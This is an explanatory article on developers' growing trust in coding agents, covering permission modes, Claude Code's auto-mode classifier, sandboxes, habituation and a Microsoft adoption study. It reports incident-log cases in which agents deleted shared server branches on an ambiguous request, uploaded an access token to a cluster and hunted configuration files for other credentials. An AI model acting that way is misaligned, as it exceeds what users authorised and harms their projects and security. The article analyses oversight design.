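# How software developers come to give coding agents more autonomy, and whether their safeguards keep pace

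## What coding agents do and how developers control them

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task in several steps, editing files and running commands as well as suggesting code. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor. Early products appeared in 2024 and more established ones in the spring of 2025, according to *Agentic Much?*, a study of agent use on the code-hosting site GitHub (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026).

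A developer gives a coding agent a task in ordinary language and decides how much autonomy it has, meaning how much it may do before a person approves, corrects or checks its work. An agent with very little autonomy needs the developer's approval for each action, while one with a lot can take a bug report and return a finished change.

### From code completion to agents

Earlier AI coding tools proposed the next line or block of code as the developer typed, and the developer accepted, changed or rejected it on the spot. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) distinguishes agents from these assistants in four ways. Agents finish tasks without continuous guidance, work across many files, break a requirement into subtasks, and deliver their work mainly through pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes submitted for review and merging. A single product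 often offers both kinds of tool. GitHub Copilot and Cursor were assistants inside the code editor before they began to offer agent functions in 2025, so a person who "uses Copilot" may be using the assistant or the agent.

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, sends it the task and a list of tools for actions such as reading a file, editing a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The model's reply may contain a tool call, a request in a fixed format to use one of those tools. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model's output signals that the task is complete. To add a feature and make the tests pass, for example, the agent might search the existing code, write the new part, use the compiler's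 error messages to correct it, and continue until the tests succeed. Some agents then commit the changes, which records them in the project's history, and open a pull request.

Permission settings apply after the agent calls a tool but before the tool runs. The harness can then run the tool immediately, prompt the developer for approval, or use another check.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude took about ten actions per user instruction on average, and in about 2 percent of sessions the average exceeded a hundred. Users made roughly 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run. The decision percentages are estimates, because a model judged from the session transcripts who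 had made the decisions.

### Permission settings, from least to most freedom

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the settings of one widely used agent, along with a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user told the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a project's history, which developers keep on their own machines and share with colleagues through a server. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

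By default, Claude Code shows a permission prompt, which asks the developer to approve a single action, before it runs a command or modifies a file. The developer's decision to allow or refuse is called action approval. Here the developer can stop the delete command if they notice that it targets the server. They could easily miss this if a harmless request to list the branches came just before and looked similar. Anthropic reports that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts and stop paying close attention over time, a decline known as approval fatigue. The acceptance rate alone does not prove inattention, since most requests may well deserve approval.

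An allow-rule is a saved setting that lets a class of actions run without a permission prompt. If an agent tries to delete branches, a rule that covers only code formatters leaves the prompt in place, but a blanket rule for shell commands lets the deletion run without one. In the second case, the developer made the decision when saving the rule, perhaps weeks earlier and with a routine test command in mind. A rule that allows any Python script is nearly as broad, because a script can run almost any command. According to Anthropic, many users set up blanket rules for convenience.

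In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, decides whether risky actions may run. It checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, but not file reads, edits inside the project or actions allowed by narrow allow-rules. Auto mode also suspends the blanket allow-rules that Anthropic knows to be dangerous, because they would let the commands most capable of causing damage bypass the classifier.

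The classifier first runs a fast yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. Whatever the filter flags goes through a slower second pass with written reasoning, which clears most of the false alarms. The input consists of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive justification cannot sway the decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could have planted instructions.

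Under the classifier's rules, anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The user's instruction, "Clean up old branches", does not mention the server, and Anthropic treats the deletion as irreversible, so auto mode should block the command. The agent then receives the reason for the refusal and can try something safer, such as deleting only the local copies. Claude Code stops and prompts the developer only after three refusals in a row or twenty in one session, so after a single refusal the developer might never learn that the agent had tried to delete shared branches. The classifier also lets some dangerous actions through, often because it mistakes a loosely related instruction for consent.

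Bypass mode turns off permission prompts without replacing them with another check. In Claude Code, the flag is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which Anthropic describes as unsafe in most situations. The delete command runs as soon as the model produces it. A developer who was watching could interrupt, but a deletion takes only a moment, and Robbes and colleagues point out that agents tend to work in the background while developers do other things. Any remaining protection lies outside the agent. For instance, the server may reject the command if the developer's account isn't allowed to delete those branches.

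Auto-approve is a broader term for letting the agent act through a whole session without manual approval of each action. It covers both auto mode and bypass mode, although only auto mode keeps a check on risky commands. A count of auto-approved sessions therefore doesn't show how many ran without any check.

### The sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. Permission settings determine who or what decides whether an action runs, while a sandbox limits the damage the action can do once it runs. Developers can combine a sandbox with any permission setting, including bypass mode.

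If the agent runs in bypass mode inside a sandbox with no network connection, a command to delete shared branches on the server will start without anyone's approval but fail because it cannot reach the server. It may still delete any copies of the branches inside the sandbox. If the developer has opened a connection so that the agent can upload its work, the delete command can use that connection too. The shared branches are then safe only if the agent's login permits uploads but not deletions.

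Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but says it takes a lot of work to maintain, because developers must configure each new capability and anything that needs network or host access breaks the isolation. Much ordinary development work needs such access, for example to download a software package or open a pull request. How much a sandbox protects therefore depends on what access the developer has allowed.

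### Checking the code and checking the actions

Code review means checking code written by an agent or a person, usually before anyone merges it. Reviewers normally work from a diff, which shows the lines that changed. Action approval means allowing or rejecting an agent's actions as it works, before they run.

A coding agent's harmful action may not appear in the code changes that a reviewer sees. If an agent deletes a branch on the server and fixes a bug in the same session, the diff shows only the bug fix, and a careful reviewer could rightly approve it. Anthropic's incident log includes similar actions that require no change to the project's code. In one case, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use.

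Code review also comes too late in such cases. Rejecting a pull request keeps bad code out of the product, but it does not restore a deleted branch or recall a leaked token. Someone who checks the server logs or the session record might find out what happened.

Approving an agent's actions is a poor way to find bugs. A developer who lets an agent edit a file and run the tests has accepted those steps, but has not necessarily established that the new code is correct. In auto mode, edits inside the project skip the classifier because people can review them afterwards through version control, which records every change to the files. This works only if someone does review them. Action approval and code review are harder to separate when an agent writes a script and then runs it, since the script is both code and a set of actions. Auto mode's classifier is supposed to assess what the script would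 do, even if the command that starts it looks harmless.

### How widespread coding agents are

Published figures for agent use range from under a quarter to nine-tenths, largely because they measure different things. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 49,000 developers for *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) and 1,100 developers and other professionals for a follow-up, *Agents on a leash* (2026). *AI Coding Agents* (2026), from JetBrains, which sells coding tools including agents, draws on a newer survey of more than 15,000 professional developers. Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub projects for traces of agents, then did the same for newly created projects in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026).

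| Source | Date of the data | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, annual survey | 2025 | Respondents using AI agents at work, at any frequency | 31% |
| Stack Overflow, follow-up | Late April 2026 | Respondents using AI agents at work, at any frequency | 59% |
| JetBrains | May–July 2026 | Professional developers using coding agents at work at least weekly | 90% |
| Robbes and colleagues | February 2026 | 128,018 GitHub projects with signs of agent use | 22–29% |
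| Robbes and colleagues, new projects | Early April 2026 | 12,794 projects created after late August 2025 | 72–76% |

Most of the rise in Stack Overflow's figures comes from daily users, whose share went from 14 to 37 percent. The comparison has two weaknesses. The question covered agents used for "development or otherwise", so some respondents may not have used them for code. The share using no AI at all also rose, from 14 to 21 percent, which suggests that the smaller poll may have reached a different mix of people.

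JetBrains found that 90 percent of respondents used agents, only weeks after Stack Overflow found 59 percent, so growth can hardly explain the gap. The executives and students in Stack Overflow's poll don't explain it either, because the figure for full-stack developers was also 59 percent. JetBrains set regional quotas and weighted the answers by factors that included familiarity with its own products. Differences in who responded and what they considered an agent probably explain a good deal of the gap. In both polls, a majority of respondents were using agents by the middle of 2026.

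Stack Overflow's next annual survey, *Developer Survey 2026*, drew 30,903 responses but does not resolve the matter. The 65.9 percent figure that TechRadar reports from it in *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* counts coding assistants and agents together. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents to the annual surveys choose to take part and that the question about AI use changed in 2026.

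The GitHub figures are based on traces of agent use, which also have problems as a measure. Robbes and colleagues looked for instruction files written for agents, commits that named an agent as author or co-author, and telltale branch names and labels. They kept active projects with at least 10 stars (a mark of interest from other users), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits. Of the 128,018 projects, 22.2 percent had traces, 15,467 of them in their files and another 12,951 only in commits or pull requests.

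The higher estimate tries to account for hidden use, since developers can switch the traces off. Among projects with file traces, only 61.03 percent also had traces in their commits. If the same proportion of adopters elsewhere have commit traces, the 12,951 projects represent about 21,220 adopters (12,951 divided by 0.6103), and the total rises to 28.7 percent. Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation. They reran the analysis in early April and estimated adoption among the older projects at 26 to 33 percent.

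The much higher share among new projects does not represent software development in general, because many of those projects are themselves tools for AI agents. Some may also have used agents to reach 5,000 lines and 100 commits within a few months, in which case the entry conditions favour adopters.

Project counts are also a poor measure of how many developers use agents, because a single contributor can make a project count as an adopter. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), which covers 25,264 pull requests by agents in 2,361 projects, found that intensive use was concentrated in a small subset of projects. In the larger projects, only a small fraction of contributors used agents. These GitHub studies do not cover private company code.

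### Adoption, autonomy and checking

The figures in the table measure whether people or projects use agents, not which permission settings developers chose or whether anyone read the resulting code. A developer can use Claude Code every day and approve each command by hand. Another may use it once a month in bypass mode and merge the code without reviewing it, and a third may auto-approve a whole session and then read every changed line.

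Who starts using agents, how much autonomy they grant, and how they check the result are separate questions. Adoption can rise while developers' control over agents tightens or loosens. Evidence about checking also has to specify what people checked, because a developer who reads every changed line may still not know that the agent deleted a colleague's branch.

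## Theories of why people follow their peers and relax their checks

Theories of why people adopt new tools and stop checking familiar ones long predate coding agents. Some describe how a practice spreads from person to person. Others describe how attention fades, how a group's standards slip, or how incentives favour a shortcut when someone else bears the risk. Agents may also have improved and need less supervision. Several of these explanations could apply to the same team, but they would produce different patterns in the data.

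### How a practice spreads

The classic account is Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). *You probably use AI because your colleagues use AI* (Henley, 2026) summarises its argument that innovations spread through social contact more than through each person's separate evaluation. Mass communication makes people aware of a tool, but they are much more likely to try it after seeing someone they trust use it successfully. If this holds for coding agents, developers should start using them soon after close colleagues do, and a company-wide announcement should have less effect on its own. Henley also mentions a case that fits the theory less well. Google developers put up a newsletter in the company's restrooms to tell people about tools, and researchers found that it did get people to try them.

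Rogers's theory, in this form, doesn't predict how far a practice will spread. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, offered a way to calculate this when people choose between two options whose benefits and drawbacks depend on what others do. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does.

His example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters, so only one person would riot.

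Let *r(t)* be the proportion who have joined by time *t*, and *F(x)* the proportion whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then *r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*, and the process stops when the proportion no longer changes. Abrupt jumps also occur with more ordinary distributions. Granovetter modelled 100 people with normally distributed thresholds averaging 25 and varied only the standard deviation. As it passed about 12.2, the final number of rioters jumped from about six to nearly 100.

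Two teams with almost the same attitudes to bypass mode could therefore end up with very different usage, with one developer using it on the first team and everyone using it on the second. Even when everyone on a team uses it, they may not approve of it. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys. Most of them did not think their crimes were right or even much want to commit them, but they would have lost status by refusing. Developers could likewise settle on a permission setting that most of them consider unwise.

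The model is of little use if most people would act regardless of others, or would never act at all. For example, people open their umbrellas together when it starts to rain because they are all getting wet. A record of who adopted when is also not enough on its own to test the model, since some set of thresholds will fit any sequence after the fact. A better test is to estimate thresholds in some groups and predict the outcome in others, as David Dozier did with family planning in 23 Korean villages. His predictions beat simpler methods only when background characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds. Granovetter warned that even then, some of those characteristics could not have been measured in advance.

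Thresholds also depend on what people can see. Colleagues may notice an agent's name on a pull request, but they can't tell from it whether the developer approved each command. The use of agents should therefore spread more easily than the practice of giving them more autonomy, unless developers discuss their settings or watch one another work.

### Why a developer might follow

A developer may simply learn a technique from a colleague, such as how to write a narrow allow-rule or set up a sandbox. If so, a good tutorial should work about as well, and the developer should keep using the technique after changing teams. Colleagues can teach each other safeguards this way as easily as shortcuts.

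Developers may also infer from their peers' experience that a practice is safe. A developer who already knows how to turn on bypass mode may wait until three colleagues have used it for months without trouble. Their experience is evidence of safety, but it is weaker if two of them were copying the third, or if none of them would have noticed the damage. An accident on the team should quickly undo this kind of influence.

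Fear of falling behind can lead developers to give an agent more autonomy even when they think doing so is dangerous. If colleagues are finishing more work, approving every command starts to seem too slow. This pressure should be greatest where developers can see each other's output or their employer ranks it, and news of an accident may do little to reduce it.

A manager's instruction can take effect without any colleague going first. Use should rise across the whole team soon after the instruction and drop if the manager withdraws it. In adoption records, this can be mistaken for peer influence because teammates all start at around the same time.

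*Becoming A Generative AI User* (Boesen and O'Neill, 2025) applies the sociologist Howard Becker's 1953 study of marijuana users to how people learn to use generative AI. Becker described three steps: learning to use the drug so that it has an effect, to recognise the effect, and to enjoy it. Boesen and O'Neill reviewed comments by 13 Reddit users in programming and AI communities and drew on interviews with seven developers. Many of the users had begun by copying others, sharing prompts or playing with the tools. They then learned where the tools helped and where they got in the way. By the third step they valued the results and knew how to get them, for instance by breaking a task into smaller pieces when the tool attempted too much.

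The study can't establish that social learning causes adoption. All seven interviewees were "AI champions", chosen because they already used AI actively, so the study can't compare them with developers who tried it and gave up. The study also covered generative AI in general and did not measure autonomy. Still, one developer regularly switched off code suggestions because they interfered with his own reasoning, which suggests that experienced users sometimes tighten their control.

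### Influence, homophily and shared circumstances

Henley cites a Microsoft study in which developers were more likely to try a command-line agent if their code reviewers had recently used it. Such an association can arise even if developers don't influence each other.

One reason peers behave alike is homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because injuries have recently forced both to give up running. Pat gains weight over the following months, and later so does Lee. The injuries explain both the friendship and the weight gain, but a researcher who didn't know about them might conclude that Pat had influenced Lee. Similarly, a shared taste for experimenting could lead two developers to work together and to turn on auto-approve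 a month apart, even if neither influenced the other.

Researchers can compare people who are otherwise alike, but only on traits that someone has recorded. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that unrecorded traits can make homophily look like influence. Suppose an unrecorded trait, such as appetite for risk, affects both whom developers work with and which settings they choose. A colleague's past choices then indicate the colleague's appetite for risk and, because similar people work together, the developer's own. Those choices therefore help predict what the developer will do next, even if neither person influences the other. Adjusting for seniority or for the developer's own past choices does not remove this problem, so observation alone cannot separate influence from homophily without strong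 assumptions.

Shared circumstances cause a similar problem. In another of Ogburn's examples, two students gain weight after fast-food restaurants replace the grocery store and gym in their neighbourhood. Developers on a team share deadlines, software licences and a manager, and they all get a new model on the same day. Comparing people within a team removes the effect of circumstances the whole team shares, but not of those that only some members share.

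The resulting error can be large. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* cites research by Aral and colleagues that attributed at least half of the observed adoptions of one social media app to homophily. Easley, Patacchini and Rojas (2020), in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, found that researchers significantly overestimate peer influence if they ignore people's earlier adoption decisions. The proportions may differ in a workplace, where people have less choice about whom they deal with.

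An experiment could test whether developers influence their colleagues or simply have similar preferences. Shalizi and Thomas explain the difference with the old question of whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. Restraining your friend makes you less likely to jump if their example influences you, but makes no difference if you both just like jumping off bridges. An employer could disable bypass mode for randomly chosen developers and see whether their colleagues use it less.

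### Habituation to repeated warnings

A developer working alone may also become less careful through habituation, which *When information security depends on font size* defines, quoting earlier research, as a "decreased response to repeated stimulation". People can habituate even to a warning they have never seen if it looks like familiar notifications. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes how the brain's response to an image weakens with repetition. A review, *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, cites an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. Some of that drop is harmless, because people need less time to reread a message they remember.

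A permission prompt may use familiar wording for a new command. If developers become habituated to these prompts, they should approve them faster and miss more dangerous commands as prompts accumulate, even if the agent has not become more reliable. A controlled experiment with coding agents found that detection fell over a session. A prompt that looks different should restore some attention, at least for a while.

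Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may reflect habit or hurry as much as trust. A permission system that learns from past decisions could treat a tired developer's clicks as a preference for more autonomy.

Some developers stop answering prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes the use of auto-approve to sessions that would otherwise involve hundreds of prompts. Reading the prompts carefully may not help much, because they show a command and the developer has to work out its effects. This is especially hard when the command runs a script.

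### Ironies of automation

Frequent prompts give a developer something to do, but someone who watches an auto-approved session has little to do except monitor it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to monitor the machine. Yet experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators also monitor poorly when the automation has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

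Operators lose skill as well. People recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it, and someone who hasn't been controlling a process lacks an up-to-date picture of its state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build that picture. A developer whose agent fails after an hour of unsupervised work has to build a similar picture, and for a problem the agent couldn't solve. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get so little practice.

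The comparison is limited because a developer can usually stop an agent and read its code at leisure, while a pilot cannot pause an aircraft in flight. But if Bainbridge's argument carries over, developers who have long delegated a kind of work should find fewer errors in it than equally experienced developers who still do it themselves, and errors should be harder to catch the rarer they are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user notices them. This would measure attention directly, but Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a system's failure rate would destroy operators' trust in it.

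People sometimes choose less automation. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She linked this to how much skill matters to workers, including how it affects their status.

### Normalization of deviance

A developer who is paying full attention can also decide that a check is no longer necessary. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for cases where an organisation relaxes its safety rules without suffering harm, and the relaxed practice becomes its standard. The concept is now part of the explanation for the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI tools, discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies the concept to AI. Rehberger argues that companies skip human oversight because "it worked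 last time", and mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security.

A few months later, Willison noticed the pattern in his own work. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), he writes that he no longer reviews every line his agents produce, even for production software. He is confident that Claude Code can handle routine jobs, such as returning the results of a database query, and it keeps doing them correctly. He compares this to relying on another team's service without reading its code, but he is uneasy with the comparison because a human team is accountable for its work and has a reputation to lose. He writes that each unchecked success increases the risk that he will trust a model at the wrong moment.

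A developer can learn little about rare accidents from a run of successes. If each session independently has a 1 percent chance of causing serious damage, the developer has about a 37 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of completing a hundred sessions without any.

Habituated developers may still believe they should read every prompt, while those for whom deviance has become normal will say that nobody needs to. If deviance has become normal, we would also expect teams to drop checks after long uneventful periods and restore them after an accident, and newcomers to adopt the looser standard without having known the stricter one. Willison's account shows that one thoughtful developer recognises the process in himself. It doesn't show how common the process is, or that his judgement about routine code is wrong.

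### Who gains and who bears the risk

Even a developer who judges the risk correctly may take too much of it if other people bear most of the losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that auto-approving a session saves a developer time worth $50 but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $100, twice the value of the time saved. But if the employer, colleagues and users bear nine-tenths of any loss, the developer's expected share is only $10, so auto-approving looks worthwhile to the developer.

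More generally, let *B* be the benefit to the developer, *p* the probability of an accident, *L* the total loss and *s* the share of the loss that falls on the developer. The developer gains whenever *B > spL*, but everyone together gains only if *B > pL*. When *B* is between *spL* and *pL*, it is sensible for the developer to take a risk that leaves the group worse off.

Willison makes a similar moral distinction. He is happy for people to build personal tools without looking at the code, since a bug hurts only them, but calls it "grossly irresponsible" when other people's information is at stake. How much of the loss falls on others varies. A developer who deletes a production database may lose their job, and their employer may gain most of the time saved. Targets can restore the developer's incentive to check less, so *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends removing those that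 discourage scrutiny, such as maximising output volume, and rewarding good oversight.

One way to test this argument would be to change only who deals with the consequences of an accident. If developers had to repair their own agents' damage at night and still granted no less autonomy than before, the argument would be much weaker. Comparing personal projects with work projects would be a poor test, because accidents at work also usually do more damage in total.

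### When more autonomy is the right response

The same arithmetic can justify more autonomy. If a better agent cuts the chance of the $100,000 loss to one in ten thousand, the expected loss falls to $10. Auto-approving a session to save $50 is then worthwhile even if the developer would bear the whole loss.

Checking also takes time and attention. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer assistance, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. If a developer approves almost every prompt without reading it, getting rid of the prompts removes little protection. Moving the agent into a sandbox at the same time may leave the project safer than before, even though the agent has more autonomy.

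Developers who are responding sensibly would loosen control after a real improvement in the agent and for tasks where it has a good record, keep control over actions they can't undo, and tighten control when the agent makes mistakes. Habituated developers would loosen control more uniformly, based more on the number of prompts or reviews they had seen than on the quality of the agent's work.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in code review. Approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of pull requests from GitHub Copilot and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of those from Devin, another coding agent. Of the reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65 percent approved more often and 35 percent less often. Reviewers' effort on comments pointed towards habituation rather than well-founded trust alone. According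 to the paper, reviewers approve more and scrutinise less either way, so the practical outcome is the same. But that outcome is much less worrying if the agents' code has improved, and approval rates cannot show whether it has. To find out, researchers would also need to follow the merged code and count the defects that reviewers missed.

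## Who started using command-line agents at Microsoft, and what changed

Some of the most detailed evidence on why developers start using agents comes from Microsoft. In early 2026 the company rolled out Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two command-line agents, which developers run by typing instructions in a text window. Three Microsoft researchers, Emerson Murphy-Hill, Jenna Butler and Alexandra Savelieva, tracked tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January 5 to April 29 and published their results in July. They examined who tried the tools, who kept using them and whether users merged more pull requests. They also drew on survey comments from engineers.

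### How the researchers measured first use

The analysis of first use covers only Copilot CLI because Microsoft did not roll out the two tools evenly, and an engineer who wasn't using Claude Code may have had no licence. The researchers also left out engineers whose Claude Code licences Microsoft had withdrawn, and two divisions that had licences for most of their staff, because both groups could have distorted the results. Engineers who had just lost Claude Code had a reason to try Copilot CLI whatever their colleagues did, while those who could easily get Claude Code had less reason to. The results kept the same direction and order when the researchers repeated the analysis on two other versions of the sample.

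For each week, the researchers recorded which engineers started using Copilot CLI, out of those who could have but had not yet done so. They compared this with the share of each engineer's colleagues who had used the tool in the previous 14 days. Because the colleagues' use came first, the engineer's own use could not have caused it.

The researchers looked at several kinds of colleague. Code-review peers are linked to an engineer through reviews of each other's code. Skip-level peers share the engineer's manager's manager, so they usually include the engineer's own team and several neighbouring ones. The researchers looked at the engineer's direct manager separately.

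### Colleagues' use and the odds of starting

Engineers were more likely to try Copilot CLI when people around them already used it. LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026) reports that the odds of starting were 216 percent higher when more than a quarter of an engineer's skip-level peers had used the tool in the previous two weeks. The odds were 54 percent higher when more than a quarter of code-review peers had used it, and 82 percent higher when the direct manager had. A quarter is the cutoff the researchers chose for their top band, not a tipping point of the kind Granovetter modelled.

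Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If an engineer has a 2 percent chance of starting in a given week (an invented baseline), the odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204. An increase of 216 percent multiplies the odds by 3.16, which gives 0.0645. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds converts them back to a probability of 0.0645 / 1.0645, or about 6.1 percent. The engineer is roughly three times as likely to start that week, but still probably won't.

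The table shows the same calculation for the other results. Its last column gives the chance of starting within 16 weeks, about the length of the study, if the weekly chance stayed the same.

| Who already uses Copilot CLI | Change in odds | Weekly chance | Chance over 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented baseline | none | 2.0% | 28% |
| Over a quarter of code-review peers | +54% | 3.0% | 39% |
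| Direct manager | +82% | 3.6% | 44% |
| Over a quarter of skip-level peers | +216% | 6.1% | 63% |

How much the chance of starting rises depends on the baseline. If engineers already had a 20 percent chance of starting each week, the same 216 percent increase in odds would raise it to 44 percent, only slightly more than double.

Distant colleagues may not have more influence than the people who review an engineer's code, because the two groups differ in size. If an engineer has three code-review peers, one user puts the group above a quarter, while a department of 60 needs 16 users. By the time 16 people in a department use a tool, their director may have recommended it or arranged training, and either could bring in more users even if none of the 16 influenced anyone.

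### Who kept using it

The researchers counted engineers as retained if they used Copilot CLI on at least five of the 14 days from first use. They also tested cut-offs of three and seven days. All three cut-offs measure only early use, so an engineer who used the tool heavily for two weeks and then stopped would still count as retained.

Colleagues had less influence on whether engineers kept using Copilot CLI than on whether they tried it. Engineers whose manager used it had 82 percent higher odds of trying it, but LeadDev reports that the association with retention was far weaker. The researchers concluded that retention depended largely on how engineers worked. Compared with engineers who had created no pull requests before they had the tool, those who had created two or more a week had 34 percent higher odds of trying it and 31 percent higher odds of staying with it. For those who had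 created up to one a week, the odds were 19 and 13 percent higher.

Engineers who had used the older Copilot assistant in the code editor were more likely to try Copilot CLI but less likely to keep using it. The researchers suggest that these engineers were open to AI tools but had a familiar one to return to. If that is right, some developers try an agent, decide that the assistant suits them better, and go back to it.

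Seniority made a modest difference to who tried the tool. Compared with mid-level engineers, the two most junior groups had 13 and 14 percent lower odds of trying it, while the group one step above mid-level had about 22 percent higher odds. But senior engineers were no more likely to keep using it, and managers did not differ detectably from mid-level engineers in either trying the tool or continuing with it. Length of service hardly mattered, except that people in their first year at Microsoft had 11 percent higher odds of trying the tool.

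One survey respondent thought agents suited senior developers because they could divide work into small pieces and review the results. The respondent doubted that junior developers, who "don't know what they don't know", could use them as effectively. Daniel Russo, a software engineering researcher at Aalborg University, told LeadDev that people try a tool for social reasons but keep using it if it fits their work. In his research on generative AI tools, compatibility with a developer's workflow was the only significant direct predictor of intention to use them.

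### Influence, similarity or instructions

The researchers say they cannot separate peer influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate with each other. The study recorded earlier Copilot use, coding activity, career stage and length of service, but as Shalizi and Thomas showed, unrecorded traits can still produce the same pattern as peer influence. The analysis also could not account for events in one engineer's week, such as a vacation or a personal project.

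*Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009), which the Microsoft researchers cite on this point, gives an idea of how much difference homophily can make. The study followed the spread of a mobile service among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger. In the first fortnightly comparison, people with at least one friend who had adopted the service were nine times as likely to adopt it as randomly chosen people without such a friend. After Aral and colleagues matched users on 46 recorded characteristics of themselves and their networks, the ratio fell to about three.

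That correction doesn't apply directly to Microsoft, because the ninefold figure came from an unadjusted comparison, while the Microsoft researchers had accounted for some differences between engineers. But the Yahoo example shows that a large association can shrink a great deal without ruling out some influence.

Instructions from management could also explain part of the pattern. The Microsoft researchers accept that a manager's use may reflect "implicit or explicit directives", and the company was encouraging AI use. In June 2025, *'No Longer Optional'* (Davis, 2025) reported that the head of Microsoft's developer division had emailed managers telling them to consider AI use in performance reviews. Around the time of the rollout, the company was asking engineers to use both Claude Code and GitHub Copilot and compare them, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft expands internal use of Claude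 Code across major engineering teams*. Survey respondents also mentioned a workshop, after which several had moved to Copilot CLI. If whole teams attended together, their members would have started using it at about the same time.

ITPro's *Microsoft says AI is finally having a 'meaningful impact' on developer productivity* describes an earlier Microsoft survey in which developers who said their employer "actively advocates" AI were seven times as likely to use it daily as those who felt their employer did not. Daily users may notice such encouragement more, so the survey doesn't show how much of the difference the encouragement caused.

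Colleagues' use was the strongest predictor of adoption that the researchers examined, but they did not separate it from pressure by managers. LeadDev's headline, that agents spread through peer pressure and not mandates, therefore goes further than the evidence. Cat Hicks, a psychologist who studies software teams, told LeadDev that some developers try a tool because their colleagues are excited about it, and others because they fear looking foolish or angering their boss. Both motives produce the same adoption figures in the short term.

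The most natural reading of the results is still that peers had some influence. Colleagues used the tool before the engineer did, the association appeared among both reviewers and the wider department, and earlier research had found that developers learn about tools effectively from one another. The size of that influence is uncertain. The researchers recommend making colleagues' use visible as a central part of a rollout, but if much of the association comes from homophily or instructions, doing so would bring in fewer new users than the odds suggest.

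### Merged pull requests

To measure output, the researchers took engineers who had used Copilot CLI or Claude Code between January 5 and 11. They estimated how many pull requests these adopters would have merged without the tools, based on engineers who never used either one. Everyone in the comparison had merged at least two pull requests during a four-week period before the rollout, and the researchers removed those with the highest and lowest earlier counts.

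The researchers randomly divided a sample of non-users into ten groups and calculated each group's daily average of merged pull requests per engineer. They then used a statistical model to estimate how the adopters' average had moved with those of the ten groups over the 461 days before the rollout. For January 5 onwards, they used the non-users' figures to predict what the adopters' average would have been without the agents. This removes the effects of anything that influences adopters and non-users alike, such as weekends, holidays and company-wide events.

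Adopters merged 24.0 percent more pull requests than the model predicted (95 percent interval, 14.5 to 33.7 percent). An engineer who would otherwise have merged 50 merged about 62. The increase was 29.4 percent in February and 20.0 percent in March and April, but the intervals overlap so much that this may not be a real decline. By contrast, Hao He and colleagues found that an early gain from Cursor in open-source projects disappeared by the third month.

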